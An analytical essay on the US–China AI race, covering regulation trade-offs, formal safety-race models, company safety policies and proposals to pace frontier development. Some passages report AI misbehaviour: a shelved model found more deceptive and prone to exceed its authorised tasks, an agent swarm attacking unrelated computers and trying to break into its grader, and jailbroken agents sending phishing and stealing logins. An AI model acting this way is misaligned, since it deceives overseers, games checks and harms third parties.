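The department's neglect of testing and oversight since then provides a stronger link. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI, and by August the Pentagon had missed its deadlines for all three. Trump's June order called for standard testing methods within 120 days, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it provided no money for the work.

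Officials who treat testing as an obstacle to speed are evidently still willing to add paperwork for an aim they care about. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract guidance to ensure that language models are truthful and politically neutral. Suppliers may have to document their models' safeguards, and they get 15 working days to answer complaints about outputs, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

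### Is regulation worth giving up for speed?

Outside the armed forces, removing rules in response to talk of an arms race speeds up deployment only if those rules were slowing companies down. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, identifies the assumption that rules slow companies down as one of three behind the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that an extra month of speed matters more to national security than any risk that oversight would reduce. The other two are that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, and that getting ahead adds more security than lightly governed deployment takes away.

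The three fit together in a simple calculation. Suppose that scrapping a rule gains a country s months, that each month of extra lead brings security benefits worth b, and that the rule would have prevented harm worth h. Scrapping it pays only if

s × b > h

If a rule barely slows companies down, dropping it would gain almost no speed, so even a very valuable lead can't justify dropping it. If rivals catch up before the leader can use its advantage, the lead brings little benefit.

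Abiri's main evidence that leads don't last is that the best American model's advantage on Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. These are percentages of Elo ratings, which have an arbitrary zero, so they do not show how much of the lead disappeared. The gap had also widened again by March 2026. He also cites two standard tests on which the gap fell during 2024, from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points on MMLU and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH. By then, though, the best models were scoring close to the maximum on both tests.

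His other evidence is better. The price of running a model at a fixed level of capability fell about 280-fold in two years, researchers move between companies and countries, and developers publish many of their models. These facts support the view that a rival will match any particular capability within months. They don't show that the leader will lose its lead, because it can develop new capabilities while rivals catch up. American models stayed ahead on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025. A government can therefore reasonably call its lead durable if it wants to stay ahead, but not if it wants to keep a dangerous capability to itself.

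Abiri points out that China regulates AI too. Since August 2023 its rules have required security assessments for many public AI services. Citing Ó hÉigeartaigh, he reports that the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, by about six months. He uses this to show that China is no "wild west", but it also undercuts his claim that rules are a small burden, since most estimates put China's entire lag in 2026 at about six months. Later Chinese models mostly cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standardised, so the delay may have occurred because the system was new.

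Many of Abiri's examples come from other industries. The median time to review a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a series of reforms that included letting the regulator charge companies fees. This shows that better funding speeds up review, not that review is faster than no review. Financial companies in a British scheme for supervised trials later raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the regulator had selected them and probably chose promising ones. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, citing American banking reforms that raised the industry's costs by over $50 billion a year. His evidence supports designing rules carefully more than it supports the idea that they are free.

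On security, Abiri argues that the main near-term defences against disinformation are labels on AI-made images, disclosure rules and legal liability, all of which depend on regulation. He worries that AI will help more people make biological weapons over the next few years, and that in the longer run companies will deploy systems nobody can control. The argument about disinformation holds up well, because platforms can apply such rules within a country to fakes made anywhere. He says less about what a rival might do with a lead, which is what his opponents fear most. He concedes that if a year's advantage were decisive, sacrificing oversight might be rational.

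Abiri also argues against a more extreme position than many of his opponents hold. Anthropic's submission to the White House, for example, combined faster deployment with government testing. For a proposal like that, officials would have to work out s, b and h separately for each rule, and Abiri's general argument cannot provide those values.

### Would companies slow down without China?

If every Chinese laboratory closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete for the same customers, investors and researchers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the existing race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Commercial rivalry probably explains most of the timing of model releases. It explains less about how fast the Pentagon deploys AI, because the Pentagon does not compete for customers, although the companies that sell to it benefit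 from urging it to move faster.

Analysts could use release dates as a rough test of whether fear of China drives American companies. If it does, the companies should bring forward their own launches more after a strong Chinese release than after an equally strong American one. If they respond to both the same way, the competitor's nationality matters little. Analysts would also need internal plans, since a company can't finish a new model in the week after a rival's announcement.

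Companies sometimes hold a model back despite pressure from both foreign and domestic rivals. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. At the time, Chinese models were a few months behind OpenAI and Anthropic was ahead of it, so neither rivalry forces a company to release every model it builds.

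However, OpenAI gave up fairly little by waiting, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A model that exceeds its instructions is also hard to sell, so the company had a commercial reason to wait as well as an ethical one. The case would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had waited long enough to lose customers.

Members of Congress have also kept proposing regulation despite the race. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December 2026, describes three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. In September, Trump answered calls for a slowdown by pointing to the American lead over China. The bills show that race talk has not ended the debate about regulation, but none of them has become law.

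### Is China racing for the same goal?

China's public plans give little sign of a race to AGI. The AI Plus plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 mentions AGI, but says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term for AGI is also less dramatic, translating more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which are the kind of general-purpose technologies that Ding's theory is about.

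Plans are weak evidence about secret intentions, and Abiri notes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's thinking from public messages and changes to its rules. How the government uses its chips is better evidence, because a state-led sprint to AGI would probably require the government to pool much of the country's scarce computing power. Transformer's writer found no concerted move to do so.

Some Chinese companies want AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions in an industry that mostly competes on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. Several leading Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, the country's only Turing Award winner, think AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. If they are right, China's robots and factories may be a route to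 AGI as well as an alternative to it.

The American government is not consistently racing to AGI either. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who, with Sacks, defined winning by market share, dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. Rendall and colleagues add that a government determined to reach AGI first would hardly have loosened its controls on advanced chips. Washington and Beijing may therefore be competing mainly for markets and military strength. That gives both reasons to hurry, but it makes it less plausible that whoever comes second loses everything.

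Beijing seems to have relaxed some rules to help its companies. When regulators finished their rules on generative AI in July 2023, they dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept the security assessments and the demand that content reflect "core socialist values". Abiri sees this as a milder Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice. The change could equally have been an attempt to help a weak economy.

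American talk of a race may also affect the debate inside China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one comment, reported by an American critic of the race framing, but if many Chinese officials reacted the same way, such talk could help bring about the race it describes.

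## Does racing make AI less safe?

Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that a developer could otherwise use to make its AI systems more capable. A developer that fears losing a race therefore has a reason to do less of it. Researchers have used mathematical models of this argument to work out how much safety work a leading developer can do without losing its lead, and when the argument fails.

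### The basic model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

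Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds that victory. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the trailing team. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. It will let the leader win as long as

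s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader tried 0.5, the trailing team could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and it would rather risk disaster than lose. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level to 0.4.

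The unit of lead in this formula is the capability that a team gives up to make its AI completely safe, rather than months or benchmark points. A team with a lead of 0.2 can therefore adopt a fifth of full safety without falling behind a rival that takes no precautions. Nobody knows how much capability full safety would require a team to give up, so nobody can convert an eight-month lag into a safety level.

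Enmity is how much a team minds losing divided by how much it minds a disaster, both compared with winning. Suppose the trailing government values winning at 100, a rival's safe victory at 0 and a disaster at −300. Losing is 100 worse than winning and a disaster is 400 worse, so its enmity is 100/400, or 0.25. A lead of 0.2 then lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.8. Two hostile governments can therefore still be careful if they fear a disaster much more than defeat.

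Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity toward the others, but their derivation uses only the trailing team's. If the United States is ahead, how much safety it can maintain without losing the race depends on how much China minds an American victory, not on how much the United States fears China.

### Can better information raise the danger?

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability vary randomly between 0 and a maximum, µ, and compare three states of knowledge. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

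| Whose capability the teams know | µ = 2, enmity 1 | µ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in both columns because a team can't tell whether the race is close. In the first column, cutting safety by one percentage point would raise the team's chance of winning by half a point. But it would also add a point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so the team would gain nothing.

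When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks with safety, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams know one another's capabilities, even two very capable teams cut safety if they are close. Extra competitors make close races more common. With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the table becomes 67%.

The table doesn't settle whether CAISI should keep its estimates of China's lag secret. Complete ignorance is unrealistic, because laboratories know roughly how good their own models are and anyone can test a rival's public ones. That leaves the second and third rows, and which of them is safer depends on the column. A government also couldn't publish only the wide gaps, because its rival would soon learn that silence meant a close race.

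The model gives a clearer reason to avoid publishing estimates that understate the gap. If enmity is 1 and the leader believes its lead is 0.2 when it is 0.4, the leader will needlessly halve its safety. Headlines that say China has caught up could cause the same harm if they rely on a benchmark that overstates China's capabilities.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. If a state is ahead by d after paying for its precautions, its chance of winning is

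1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time if m is 5 and 98% of the time if m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the earlier formula, Δ/e, returns.

In one of the paper's simulations, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6, the point at which a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. In less decisive races, publication did more good than harm. States that discover a wide gap compete less, and those that discover a narrow one have less reason to cut safety because doing so only slightly improves their chance of winning.

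The case for secrecy therefore depends on how decisive a small lead would be. AI companies that fall a few months behind usually keep most of their customers, so a small lead is probably not very decisive commercially, though it might be in a contest for a lasting military advantage.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to show how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States then spent heavily. It went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it could ignite the atmosphere, though calculations had by then made this look very unlikely.

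But the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which would explain much of the urgency. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Racing can't explain those later risks, though habits formed during a race might.

### Other versions of the race

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. This is optimistic for AI, because a trailing developer's models can also do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take fewer precautions when the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, since each then relies partly on the other's care. If both sides' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, the safety level under complete ignorance falls by up to 45%.

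They also suggest that races involving autocracies are more dangerous. Democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties in war, so autocratic leaders may mind a technological disaster less. A democracy facing such a rival would lower its own safety in response. They infer this from conduct in war, and offer no evidence that Chinese leaders mind AI disasters less than American ones do.

Whether a larger lead makes the race safer can depend on how hostile the two sides are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the two sides are moderately hostile, the trailing state avoids the risky technology until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same model, a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high. Presumably a state that expects to lose, and dreads losing, has little reason to avoid the risk.

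*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a simpler choice. Two states can either race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make it safe. The danger is again greatest when the two are nearly level. But if both fear a catastrophe enough, pausing is in each one's own interest.

A simplified example shows how much fear this takes. Suppose two equally capable states are pausing, the winner will eventually gain everything, and each has an even chance, worth 0.5. If one of them raced and was then certain to come first, it would have an 85% chance of a safe win and a 15% chance of a catastrophe that costs C times what a win is worth. Racing is the worse choice when

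0.85 − 0.15C < 0.5

or when C is above about 2.3. If the risk of catastrophe were 5%, C would have to be above 9. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely, so their model is better at showing what the decision depends on than at predicting it. Two of them also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

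Experiments with people offer some support for the models, but less than the researchers suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe and moved one step, or chose Unsafe, moved one and a half steps and got a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

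Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that the odds of playing Unsafe were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just done so.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. Among players who had just played Safe against a Safe opponent, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that a lead slightly raised those odds. Every pair was in a race, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one.

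### Is an authoritarian lead the greater danger?

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would bring three dangers: being overtaken, war and loss of control. Only one country can win, and it may not be the United States. The risk of being overtaken counts against racing only if American efforts make China try harder, because a rival already determined to win would be just as dangerous if the United States did not race. Rendall and colleagues think talk of a race could make China try harder.

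A race could cause a war by speeding up military automation, which leaves less time for decisions in a crisis. A nuclear power that was losing ground might even let AI decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might also attack first. Rendall and colleagues see reasons for doubt, since both countries have nuclear weapons and leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to fight over it. The possibility still complicates the basic race model, because a large lead allows the leading country to be careful but would also most frighten the trailing country into attacking.

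Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the worst danger. They argue that careless development is faster and easier than safe development, so a race would shorten the time for safety research, draw money away from it and encourage secrecy. The least careful developer could then decide the outcome for everyone.

This danger also gives rivals a common interest, because no government wants another to lose control of a superintelligent system. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect countries to have good reason to share safety methods, as the United States did when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the basic model, a more efficient way to make AI safe lets the leader make its AI safer with the same lead.

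Anthropic's *2028* (2026) takes the opposing view that an authoritarian lead is among the greatest dangers. Repressive governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and enforce orders, and powerful AI could remove that limit. The company cites China's use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang. It also asks what Beijing could have done if a Chinese laboratory had been the first to build a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview.

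Anthropic agrees that a close race weakens safety. It expects companies in such a race to release models without prudent testing and governments to delay regulation. It proposes widening the American lead to between 12 and 24 months, mainly by tightening export controls and stopping distillation. Both measures would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company also has a commercial interest in them.

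In the formula, a wider lead doesn't raise safety if enmity grows by the same proportion. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while China's enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. Rendall and colleagues worry about provoking China, while Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories will lack the chips to compete whatever Beijing wants. Both may be right, since tighter chip controls could leave China more hostile but less able to catch up.

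Even if Anthropic is right about authoritarian rule, a race may be no safer. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster has an enmity of 1, and will accept almost any risk to avoid losing if it falls behind. Rendall and colleagues cite a comparison of this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

Anthropic has a good objection to the word "race", which it says wrongly implies a finish line. The race models also assume one. In a contest that never ends, a developer that releases a dangerous AI system must live with the consequences, so it has more reason to be careful.

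### Safety commitments that mention competitors

The safety policies of two leading American developers take competitors into account. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

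That last condition sets a minimum that depends on other companies' safeguards. If every company adopted the same rule, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier version included a commitment to pause development if the company could not keep risks acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version drops the promise to do so alone. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that passage, as well as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors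 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which was still there in the July version. In the new policy, Anthropic gave up a strong promise about its own conduct but offered outsiders more information about the risks through regular risk reports and external review.

These are the clearest cases of developers citing competition as a reason to change a safety commitment. But the passages refer to other developers without singling out Chinese ones, so they may reflect rivalry among American companies at least as much as rivalry with China.

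Competition is also probably not the whole explanation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that blaming "competitive pressures" leaves a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong". It leaves out, for example, that a promise to pause is easy to keep while models are harmless. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* says that the company's earlier models were too limited to pose severe risks in areas such as biology, even without safeguards, and that this was about to change. As models become dangerous, keeping the old promises starts to cost money, and even a company with no rivals might want to loosen them.

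By contrast, legal requirements have made companies in the same race more open about safety, though more paperwork does not guarantee more safety. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI has also published a document explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice.

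A looser policy also doesn't prove that a company has released a more dangerous model. OpenAI already had its clause about competitors when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over poor results in alignment tests. Regulators could check whether competition weakens safety in practice by comparing how long companies test models released just after a rival's launch with how long they test others.

### Why do Chinese models have weaker safeguards?

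The strongest evidence of a national difference in safety comes from CAISI's September 2025 tests of DeepSeek. The testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safety training. NIST reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, then obeyed 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In separate tests in a simulated environment, hijacked software agents built on R1-0528 sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

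The basic race model predicts that when the race is close enough to make the leader cut corners, the trailing team's safety level is lower than the leader's by exactly the size of the lead. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the trailing team chooses 0.2.

But other factors could produce a similar difference. Defending a model against jailbreaks takes skilled staff and repeated testing, and Chinese companies have much less money. DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so users can remove the safeguards, which gives the company less reason to spend money on them.

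Chinese developers may also work hardest on what their government checks, including political content. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. Some of this may come from the Chinese text in their training data, but the finding still suggests that regulation influences what developers control.

If racing were the main cause of poor safeguards, safeguards should weaken as competition intensifies. The evidence so far looks more like a lasting difference. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American models, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Money, law and open release could explain poor safeguards in several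 models over a year at least as well as racing could.

Chinese laboratories also publish little about safety. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but outsiders can check its claim.

AI models may be tested for safety even when their developers publish no results. In July 2025, CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that CAICT's tests have found high risks but that most of the reported results are anonymous. The companies therefore learn about their weaknesses without facing much public pressure to fix them.

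Some kinds of safety are improving despite the competition. *AI Safety in China* reports that Concordia AI's monitoring for the first quarter of 2026 showed better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control. A race that weakened all safety work equally would not produce this split. Customers and regulators notice misuse quickly, so companies have reason to prevent it even when in a hurry. They have less immediate reason to work on loss of control, where Rendall and colleagues expect racing to do the most damage.

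The race models cover what rivals know about each other's capability, but mostly leave out what happens when rivals can't see each other's precautions. This matters for OpenAI's clause, which requires the company to judge whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable to its own. If a Chinese laboratory tests its models carefully but publishes nothing, an American company may assume the laboratory is careless and lower its own standards. Publishing safety results could prevent that mistake without revealing how close the race is.

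## How large a lead would let a country slow down?

A country that leads in AI can slow down to work on safety, letting its rival close some of the gap. On 12 September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that American companies do this. He argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. But he also says, in a passage Qian quotes, that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. A government that followed this rule and overestimated the lead by three months would plan three more months of safety work than its lead allowed.

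### Amodei's plan

In 2023, Amodei saw little use in slowing down to gain time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Two developments changed his mind. AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he says progress had been drastically faster since about the summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computers unrelated to its task and tried to break into the program that graded it. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

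The plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Third, democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

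Anthropic compares its evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Aditya Sinha objects in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) that those supervisors work for the regulator, while Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and keeps a narrow power to redact what they report. thezvi adds that the companies have given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

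*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turns the plan into an outline for legislation. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. According to thezvi, Amodei wants individual states to be able to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm, and he supports three bills to tighten export controls. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

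### What a lead can buy

Suppose the United States is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of China's speed. China then closes the gap by 1 − f months of progress every month, so the two countries are level after

L / (1 − f)

months. With an eight-month lead and American progress at half speed, this takes 16 months. American companies make eight months' worth of progress in that time, so they have gained eight months for safety work.

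If American companies would otherwise have moved at China's speed, using up a lead of L months delays them by L months in total, however much they slow down. China will reach any given level of capability L months after the United States would have reached it at full speed, so the United States can't wait longer than that without coming second. An eight-month lead lasts 32 months if American companies work at three-quarters speed and eight months if they stop completely, but the total delay is eight months either way.

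Most estimates of the lead in 2026 are between four and eight months, so using all of it would allow a shorter delay than the year or two that Amodei wants. It would also leave China level with the United States. A government that wanted a year of delay and six months in reserve would need a lead of 18 months. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, but this can be true only if something also slows China down.

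An error in the measured lead changes the delay by the same amount. If the real lead is four months rather than eight, China catches up after the United States has spent eight months at half speed. By month 16, when officials expected parity, the United States is four months behind. If the real lead is 12 months, officials who plan for eight give up four months of possible safety work.

The capability lag would change too late to help them correct such mistakes. It would stay at eight months for the first eight months, while China caught up with models that American companies built before they slowed down, and then fall to zero over the next eight. But the gap in capability would start to shrink at once. On Epoch AI's index, where the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, the gap would fall from about nine points to seven in the first four months. One new model could hide a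 change that small, but it would at least be a warning.

Pacing can also distort the public figures. If laboratories in the leading country spend extra months testing finished models before releasing them, the lag between public models shrinks even though the laboratories' real lead does not.

The calculation changes if China partly copies the United States. Suppose a share k of China's progress depends on American progress, through distillation or published research, and slows in proportion to it. The countries are then level after L / ((1 − k)(1 − f)) months, and the total delay is L / (1 − k). If half of China's progress depends on America's, an eight-month lead buys 16 months of delay:

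| American lead | American speed | Share of China's progress that depends on America's | Months until level | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 50% | none | 16 | 8 months |
| 8 months | 75% | none | 32 | 8 months |
| 4 months | 50% | none | 8 | 4 months |
| 8 months | 50% | half | 32 | 16 months |
| 8 months | stopped | half | 16 | 16 months |

Nobody knows how large k is. China's lag stayed fairly steady while the American frontier sped up, as we would expect if Chinese developers were following American ones. But both countries may have benefited from the same new methods.

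The effect of a crackdown on distillation depends on whether Chinese laboratories can replace what they lose. If they can't, they fall to half speed in this example, and American companies could run at half speed indefinitely without losing ground. If they replace all of it with their own research, they will no longer slow down when American companies do, and the delay falls back to eight months.

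### A lead of 12 to 24 months

In May 2026, four months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic proposed a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would allow the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but leave no margin.

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened chip controls, stopped distillation and sped up the adoption of AI, and democracies set the rules. In the other, it has left the loopholes open, and Chinese laboratories are close behind or ahead. The company wants to avoid a close race partly because it expects that such a race would discourage caution. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead.

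The upper end of the target looks very ambitious. CAISI put the lag at about eight months in May 2026. It would reach 12 months by the start of 2028, about 20 months later, if Chinese developers advanced at four-fifths of the American pace, and 24 months if they advanced at one-fifth. Even if the deadline were the end of 2028, a 24-month lag would require them to advance at no more than about half the American pace.

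Anthropic relies mainly on compute to produce this slowdown. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, and a forecast that Huawei's output will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027. But RAND already put the American advantage at six or ten times in 2025, and the lag has stayed well under two years. Anthropic replies that AI now does more of the research, so the same compute advantage should widen the lead faster. That could be right, but it depends on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei also wants to limit.

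Timing is another problem. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei expects chip controls and better protection against theft to widen the lead over three to five years. But he fears a dangerous swarm within 6 to 12 months. If one appeared that soon, American companies would have to rely on the lead they already have.

A larger lead over China would also not affect the rivalry between American companies. The plan's second step, coordination among companies in democracies, is therefore necessary however far behind China is.

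Anthropic has a commercial interest in pacing as well as in chip controls. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Limits on progress could protect its position, but a leading company also gives up revenue when it delays a better model.

### Would any lead be enough?

In December 2026, Qian argued that no one in Washington names a lead that would be enough. Amodei's phrase, "as large as possible", gives officials no point at which to start slowing down. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is a forecast of the lead that tighter controls could achieve, and the company does not say that American developers should slow down once they reach it.

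Qian thinks the goal keeps changing because people count Chinese strengths that have little to do with frontier models. When benchmarks show China months behind, they worry that its talent or electricity supply will let it catch up, although neither can make up for a lack of chips before a slowdown ends.

A third worry is that China's AI developers benefit, as many people assume, from the large amount of information the government collects about its citizens. Qian replies that Chinese and American laboratories train on largely the same internet, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese. Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers, and the companies that own them have little reason to share their data. Frontier developers increasingly depend on specialised data, such as worked examples of difficult tasks, and Chinese laboratories still buy some of theirs from abroad.

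Other people concede that the United States leads in models but say China leads in factories, robots or open-weight downloads. On this view, the lead in models is America's only advantage, and America must keep all of it. Qian is right that this belief would justify never slowing down, since a bigger lead in models will not give America more robots. But the belief could be partly correct, since a country that adopts AI faster can make up for having less capable models.

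Some observers think the current lead is large enough to allow a slowdown. thezvi believes the United States can take reasonable precautions now, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it did catch up. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's position.

A government could make this dispute easier to handle by naming the danger it wants to avoid. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) suggests asking whether China could carry out cyberattacks that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from. Officials could then estimate how many months' warning they would need to prepare defences, and keep that much of their lead in reserve. The answer might differ for drones, which depend on factories as much as on AI models.

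### Could widening the lead make China race?

When one state takes steps to protect itself, its rival may feel threatened and respond in kind, leaving both less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. American officials may think a larger lead gives them time to slow down, but Bauschard argues that Beijing could see it as a sign that its own time to act is running out. A 2025 FP Analytics report cited by Bauschard warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it succeeded.

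Even a peaceful reaction could cancel the benefit of a larger lead. Suppose chip controls widen the lead from eight months to 12, but China responds by speeding up its progress by a quarter. If American companies then run at half speed, China closes the gap by three-quarters of a month every month and draws level after 16 months. The United States has gained eight months of delay, the same as the original lead would have allowed.

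There is little direct evidence that China would respond this way. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its main programmes to build a domestic chip industry years before the American controls, so the controls can't have caused them. The controls may still have made Beijing more determined. If a lack of chips is holding Chinese laboratories back, they may be unable to speed up, however much their government wants them to.

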